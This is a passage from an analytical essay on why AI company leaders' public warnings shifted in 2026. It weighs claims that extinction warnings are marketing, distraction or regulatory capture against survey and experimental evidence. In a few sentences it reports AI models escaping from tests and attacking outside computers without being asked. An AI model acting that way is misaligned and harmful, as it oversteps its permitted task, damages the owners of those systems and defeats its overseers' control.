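| Lobbying, 2022–26 | Partial | Partial | None | Strong | Partial | Partial | Partial |
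| Investor filings, 2018–26 | Partial | Partial | Partial | None | Partial | Strong | None |
| Resignations and calls to slow down, 2026 | Strong | Partial | Strong | Partial | None | Partial | Partial |

Regulation is marked strong in the most cases, but this partly reflects which cases were chosen. Politics was bound to matter in lobbying and in pledges to governments, just as investors were bound to matter in filings. The withheld models and the extinction statement are more informative because no law required either. In both cases, the evidence is strongest for the founders' beliefs as a driver.

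### The change in talk about jobs

During 2026, several executives softened their warnings about jobs, while OpenAI and Anthropic strengthened theirs about loss of control. A cause that affected all warnings equally would have moved both in the same direction, so this difference helps test explanations for the changes.

In April, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, asked for calmer language about AI, a week after a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home. Authorities found a manifesto that warned of human extinction. Lehane told the *San Francisco Standard* that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible". He wanted the industry to better explain how AI would benefit people and their families.

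The message had changed little by April, when Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* noted that Amodei was still warning of a "serious employment crisis". By June it had changed a good deal, as Gizmodo's *The CEOs are No Longer (Publicly) Threatening to Replace Humans With AI* showed by comparing executives' earlier and later statements. Fortune (2026) traces two changes in Amodei's position.

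| Speaker | Earlier statement | Statement in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, OpenAI | Jobs are "definitely going to go away, full stop" (2023) | "Delighted to be wrong" about entry-level office jobs (May) |
| Lehane, OpenAI | The industry should "be straight up" about who might lose work (2025) | Some of the talk about AI is irresponsible (April) |
| Suleyman, Microsoft AI | AI will fully automate most office tasks within 12 to 18 months (early 2026) | Automating tasks need not eliminate jobs (June) |
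| Amodei, Anthropic | AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs in one to five years (May 2025) | Automation lets people produce far more (May), then a stronger warning again (June) |

Huang had long argued that AI would create as many jobs as it displaced, so he had less to take back. In May, he called it "too lazy" for chief executives to blame AI for layoffs, according to CTV News.

The available evidence could have made executives calmer about jobs and more worried about losing control of AI. The Yale Budget Lab found no significant change since late 2022 in the mix of occupations or in how long workers from occupations highly exposed to AI stayed unemployed (Rogelberg, 2026, *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*). Altman said he had expected more entry-level jobs to disappear by then, though he added that the danger might still come. Over the same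 months, the evidence about loss of control became more worrying because models escaped from tests and attacked outside systems.

But the job figures had been unremarkable for years, and several executives changed their message within about two months of Lehane's request. Models that can do more research on their own should also make large job losses more likely later. 凤凰网科技's *美国科技巨头态度突变* (2026) repeats from the *Wall Street Journal* two explanations by David Autor, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Executives may have noticed that the labor market was changing more slowly than they expected, or realized that saying their product would destroy the economy was bad for business.

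Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* (2026) suggested that the planned share sales of OpenAI and Anthropic could have encouraged the softer tone. The sales can't be the whole reason, because Microsoft already had public shareholders and its AI chief softened his message too. Investors also don't always want reassurance about jobs. Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* (2026) describes a conflict between investors, who want proof that spending on AI pays off, and employees, who don't want to hear that their company might replace them.

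Amodei's own change suggests that the audience mattered. He presented his calmer argument on May 5 at an Anthropic press briefing on financial services, sitting beside Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase (Fortune, 2026). He argued that if AI does 90% of a job, people will do the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. Employment then holds steady only if customers want ten times as much of the work. If they want only five times as much, employers need half as many people. If AI learns to do the last 10%, the argument no longer applies.

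A month later, writing about policy, Amodei again predicted large-scale job displacement and argued that governments and businesses should not accept mass unemployment for the sake of progress, according to Business Today's *'We should do everything we can to prevent it'* (2026). The two messages can both be true, since people might become more productive for a few years and then lose their jobs. But he stressed the productivity gains to an audience interested in banking and the job losses to legislators.

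Anthropic as a whole softened less than OpenAI. The same week Altman said he was glad to have been wrong, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah said at the Vatican that AI might displace human labor "at very large scale" (Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026)). In June, Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026) still discussed AI as a general substitute for human labor. Both companies saw the same employment figures and were preparing to sell shares, so their difference probably comes more from their leaders' beliefs or the reputation each wanted.

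General public hostility doesn't explain why warnings about jobs and control diverged. In the October AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. But a company can respond to fear of losing control by inviting evaluators in or offering to slow down, while it can't easily promise that customers won't use its product to cut staff. Job losses were also the main fear in a survey that TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* reported in August, so executives had particular reason to be careful when discussing them.

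Companies had written little about jobs in their formal documents even before the change. In documents that Saeri and colleagues gathered mostly in January and February 2026, only three of the 100 largest companies acknowledged that AI might cause unemployment or inequality. The executives had made their predictions mainly in interviews and essays, where they could easily change them.

In May 2026, the evidence about jobs and the companies' commercial interests both favored a calmer message, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. If AI begins to cause large job losses while the public is still hostile to data centers, the evidence will favor stronger warnings, but commercial interests will still favor calm. Executives' statements at that point will show much more clearly which matters more to them.

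## Are the warnings marketing?

AI companies' warnings reach customers, investors and regulators, and many critics think the companies make them to influence these audiences. Critics who call the warnings marketing mean at least three things. Some say the warnings advertise how powerful the product is. Others say they distract people from the harm AI already does, or help large companies win rules that shut out smaller rivals.

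These charges can conflict, because frightening legislators would help a company that wants rules to burden its rivals but hurt one that wants to escape regulation. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) notes that talk of existential risk can help a company by making the technology look sophisticated, shaping regulation, attracting recruits and encouraging investment. It also recommends testing disputed claims in the debate empirically. So far, researchers have tested the distraction charge much more than the other two.

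### Danger as an advertisement

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, the communication scholar Michael Serazio (2026) argues that companies with enormous valuations have to be selling something very powerful, and nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilization. If AI can do that, he writes, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". He thinks the warnings work as advertising even if the danger is real, and whether or not anyone intends them to. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, Marx (2026) adds that stories about rogue AI agents attract press coverage and impress potential investors.

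In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour calls this "criti-hype", a word Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". Someone who warns that AI will soon outwit humanity accepts the industry's boldest claim about its product and disagrees only about whether that is good. Seymour doesn't doubt that Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic meant what they said in September 2026.

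Others suspected the warnings were more calculated. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics had long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that when Hubinger backed Coxon's warning, weeks before Anthropic's share sale, many people saw it as either a communications disaster or a deliberate attempt to sell through fear. When the same post can look like either a blunder or a clever campaign, it is hard to infer the motive from its content.

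Garrison Lovely, who writes Obsolete, made a good argument against the marketing explanation in December 2024. If talk of extinction sold AI, the heads of other large technology firms should have joined in, but almost all of them avoided the subject or dismissed it. Nvidia's market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT's release, while its chief executive compared AI to a microwave oven. Lovely concluded that if AI companies had ever needed fears of doomsday to attract investors and engineers, they no longer did.

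The Nvidia example shows that a company can grow very fast without warning about extinction, but warnings may still help the companies that issue them. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every AI developer, so it gains from excitement about AI no matter who creates it, and Jensen Huang could leave the warnings to his customers.

The companies' paid advertising is more useful evidence. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. Some of the ads show AI organizing a book club or writing a child's fan letter. In ads for ordinary customers, the companies seem to prefer promoting AI's usefulness to promoting its danger. They also had reason to worry about frightening the public. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described the labs as "in full panic" about how much people disliked AI, even before Coxon's post. Scott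 Alexander thinks it would be "incredibly dumb" to plot to sell AI by warning about it.

Investors may react differently from customers, but a warning can lower a company's value as well as raise it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company is worth $2 trillion if AI becomes extremely powerful, $200 billion if it doesn't, and nothing if the government blocks its products. If investors put the chance of a block at 5% and the chance of extremely powerful AI at 30%, they should value the company at about $703 billion. If a warning raises the chance of powerful AI to 35% but the chance of a block to 15%, the value barely changes, to about $706 billion. If the chance of a block rises to 16% instead, the value falls to about $697 billion, less than before the warning.

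Nobody on either side of the argument has measured those two effects. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, as warnings spread. But *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) points out that ChatGPT probably caused both the investment and the worry. Anthropic's shares jumped on November 30, 2026, when it announced a six-week delay, but Amodei published his call for strict new laws the same day. One day's trading can't show whether investors liked the delay, the call for laws, or something else.

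Better tests are possible now that Anthropic has a share price. Researchers could compare its movements after many warnings with those of similar companies' shares when those companies said nothing. They could also show corporate buyers identical descriptions of a model, add a warning about catastrophic risk to half of the descriptions, and ask what each buyer would pay.

### Who else believes it

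Some critics go further and say the industry made the danger up. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, presents extinction by AI as a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". But Katja Grace, who blogs as worldspiritsockpuppet, knew people who worried about AI risk before any of the leading AI companies existed, and several founders had warned of it before they had anything to sell.

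A reader of Grace's account wrote that company leaders obviously didn't invent the idea of AI risk, but they might still be using it. Her history can't settle whether they are. The idea is unusually useful to a company because it implies that AI will be hugely important without sounding like a boast.

Scientists with no AI company to promote share the concern. In 2023, Grace's research group surveyed people who had published at six leading venues for AI research. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group wrote to about 20,000 researchers, everyone whose contact details it could find, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, took part. One version of its question asked how likely future AI was to wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered that version. The median answer was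 5%, but a minority gave much higher numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

The survey asked about such outcomes in four ways to see whether the wording mattered. The median answer was 5% for three versions and 10% for the other. According to Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Alexander reports similar results from the 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, whom he describes as mostly academics without a company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance to such outcomes, and 72% wanted the field to give safety research higher priority.

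Only 15% of the researchers contacted responded, and worried ones might have been more willing to answer. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing the topic only as the future of AI progress and by paying people to take part. It also looked separately at respondents who had thought little or very little about machines smarter than humans. Their median was also 5%, so a high response from committed campaigners can't explain the result. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that most groups responded at similar rates, though women took part less often.

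For comparison, the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard was a heavily skewed sample. Before the event began, its mean answer to nearly the same question was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' figure.

The survey is much better evidence of what AI researchers believe than of what will happen. Scientific American ran an article about it headlined *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, and AI Impacts itself sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. Another survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that many skilled AI researchers have had limited exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety, which could make their estimates too low or too high. A median of 5% means that at least half the respondents thought the chance was 5% or less, so a journalist could fairly report either that researchers take extinction seriously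 or that most of them don't expect it.

Alexander overstates his case when he calls the marketing stories "clearly false". He writes that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio belonged to a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until May 2023. His example of Yann LeCun is stronger, because LeCun says he isn't worried and now runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

The survey and the history together show that people with no AI to sell also believe in the danger. They don't explain why an executive mentions it at a particular time. A company could still warn about it to sound important, and the warning would be more credible because independent scientists already took the danger seriously.

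### Distraction and the tobacco comparison

In December 1953, the heads of several US cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss research on the harm from smoking. They asked for more evidence instead of disputing the findings directly, and other industries copied the answer that "more research is needed". In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI companies have found a new strategy, which is to direct attention to much larger future harms instead of casting doubt on present ones. He notes that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe.

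Kayser-Bril works for AlgorithmWatch, an organization that investigates automated decision-making, and his best example comes from Europe. Lawmakers negotiating the AI Act worried mainly about documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement in a speech and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules AI companies had accepted in the United States. Kayser-Bril writes that she later pushed to weaken much of the Act.

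The order of events doesn't show that the extinction statement weakened the law, though it is suggestive. OpenAI had already lobbied for lighter European rules in 2022, months before the statement, by offering ordinary reassurance about GPT-3. Kayser-Bril also finds it telling that no executive who signed the March 2023 letter calling for a moratorium kept to one, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had not signed the letter.

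Swoboda and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same history. Tobacco and energy executives usually played down the risks of their products, so it would be odd if AI executives gained by exaggerating theirs. Politicians frightened by the warnings might well regulate AI more, including its present harms.

Both readings overlook a difference between the products. A smoker who believes that cigarettes cause cancer can avoid much of the danger by not buying them, so the company loses a customer. Someone who believes that a future AI system might kill everyone gains no protection by canceling a chatbot subscription today. AI companies can therefore admit an enormous future danger without losing many sales. Nuclear companies were in a worse position, because frightened neighbors could stop a power station. AI companies may be moving closer to that position, since local opposition has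 begun to block data centers.

Some technology companies still use the tobacco approach. Kayser-Bril notes that in a March 2026 trial over the design of addictive systems, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies' products. In 2024, Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which AI safeguards worked, which was also, in a way, a request for more research before strict rules. But Anthropic accepted that the danger existed, an admission the cigarette companies were trying to avoid.

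Philosophers have examined the distraction argument step by step. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it as a claim that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype and investment
- it lets technology executives dominate debates about policy while they ask to regulate themselves
- it lets companies steer discussion toward future risks
- it leads politicians to write laws about future systems

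The argument is that if talk of existential risk has all these effects, it distracts people from present harms. The philosophers asked whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would take attention away from present harms. They found little support for the argument. In 2024, for example, California's Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed SB 1047, the bill about catastrophes.

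They do accept that some trade-offs are real. Removing bias from training data may do nothing to stop a powerful system from escaping control, so funding one doesn't always help with the other. One author works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, but readers can check the argument for themselves. Its weakest point is probably the California example, because we can't tell from the bills that passed how many others legislators might have written if they had not spent months on SB 1047.

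*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, conducted between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

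Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much impact each would have. If frightening headlines distract people from immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, those who read them should have rated these harms lower than the control group did.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
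|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted theirs because they tested many hypotheses. Six of the seven changes go against the distraction theory, though only one of those six is clearly more than chance. The seventh, a drop in perceived impact in the second study, just missed that threshold and did not reappear in the larger third study. In every group, people considered immediate harms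 more likely than existential ones.

The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or lost jobs. They are weaker evidence about politics, because a participant can rate two dangers as serious, while a legislative committee with time for only ten hearings has to choose between them. The studies also measured opinions right after one short reading session, so they can't show how years of coverage affect journalists, regulators or research budgets.

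Other research suggests a subtler version of the charge. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argues that talk of extinction has not produced lasting public action, while concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. A company that wanted to keep the public passive might therefore prefer to talk about extinction. This would fit the way several executives softened their warnings about jobs in 2026 while OpenAI and Anthropic strengthened theirs about control. It fits the companies' formal documents less well, because developers of general-purpose AI acknowledged discrimination far more often than misalignment.

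In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Gary Marcus (2026) says that constant attention to the end of the world has made AI's present harms worse. He may be right, but nobody has yet measured how large this effect is.

### Rules that keep rivals out

The conservative columnist Erick Erickson makes the charge of regulatory capture in The Alpena News (*Against AI regulatory capture*, 2026). He argues that a company that can't get rid of a law can take over the people who enforce it. As an example, he writes that airlines took control of the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major long-distance airlines in 40 years.

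AI companies have also asked to make the kind of agreements with rivals that regulators normally forbid. Amodei's plan for pacing includes such agreements, and competition authorities distrust them because companies that limit output together can keep prices high. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) told the companies to stop pretending that antitrust law has to be suspended "so you can form a cartel".

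People with very different politics share this worry. On the left, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called President Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but opposed leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The libertarian magazine Reason argued in *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) that fear of superintelligence makes AI "less transparent and more consolidated". Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos gives this argument some support. Some of the world's largest companies got the model first while most small companies had to wait, though the restriction also kept it from attackers.

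Obsolete replies that most of the industry doesn't want regulation, whatever companies say. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which they could have supported if they had wanted expensive rules to hold back their rivals.

This is a strong argument against an industry-wide plan, but a weaker one against a plan by any single company. Anthropic supported California's later law and has paid for campaigns for stricter rules, and it could afford mandatory testing more easily than a company trying to catch up. It therefore has a plausible motive for seeking regulatory capture, but so far there is no evidence that this motive was decisive.

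The two models that the government forced off the market in June 2026 both belonged to Anthropic. A company planning to capture its regulator is unlikely to have wanted that. But capture can take many years, and companies can capture an agency they originally opposed. The airline example is a reason to design an AI regulator carefully whether or not Amodei is sincere.

In AI, nobody has shown that a warning about extinction led to a rule that kept a competitor out of the market. California's law on frontier developers is just over a year old. Researchers could begin to test the accusation by counting how many companies train frontier models before and after such laws take effect, and by asking those that gave up whether the rules or the price of computing stopped them.

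### Sincere, profitable and possibly wrong

Many critics are too quick to treat a benefit from the warnings as proof of a motive. Bristow and colleagues note that academics who talk about existential risk can promote corporate interests without meaning to, and that news organizations gain readers from stories about it. Bengio's warnings, for example, can benefit OpenAI without being intended as advertising for it.

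The companies' defenders sometimes make the reverse mistake of assuming that a sincere warning can't also be marketing. An employee at a leading AI company told Lovely that the founders' worry about extinction was "usually" genuine. Even if that is true, a founder who believes in the danger can still choose to describe it just before a share sale, and the company's sales staff can use the speech whatever the founder intended.

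Sincere people can also be wrong about the risk. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026) is sure the insiders believe what they say, but calls them ideologues who have talked each other into extreme conclusions. The reader of Grace's post offered a gentler explanation: people who expect AI to be enormously important are more likely to start AI companies. The heads of those companies would then take the danger more seriously than most people do, even if they were wrong about it.

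Seymour thinks they are mistaken because a language model has no goals of its own, any more than a thermostat does. He argues that its apparent goals are only regular patterns in its output, and a pattern can't form plans to protect itself. But the danger depends on what a system does, and it may not matter whether the system wants anything. In 2026, OpenAI's models attacked computers unrelated to their task, although nobody had asked them to. The owners of those computers would have had the same problem whether or not the models had goals. The attacks don't show that more capable models will threaten humanity, and that claim is still a forecast.

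Marcus suggests judging each statement by what the speaker is in a position to know. Coxon worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for about three years, so he is a good witness to what people there think, but his forecast of human extinction needs separate evidence.

Karpf wants to slow the industry down, but he doesn't trust its leaders to organize it or the Trump administration to regulate it well. He puts his hopes in local fights over data centers and in the collapse of what he considers a financial bubble. He also worries that each leader is convinced humanity's fate depends on his own company winning the AI race. If Karpf is right, the leaders' sincerity is not entirely reassuring, because an executive who believed that only his company could be trusted to win might keep racing after a cynical one would have quit for lack of profit.
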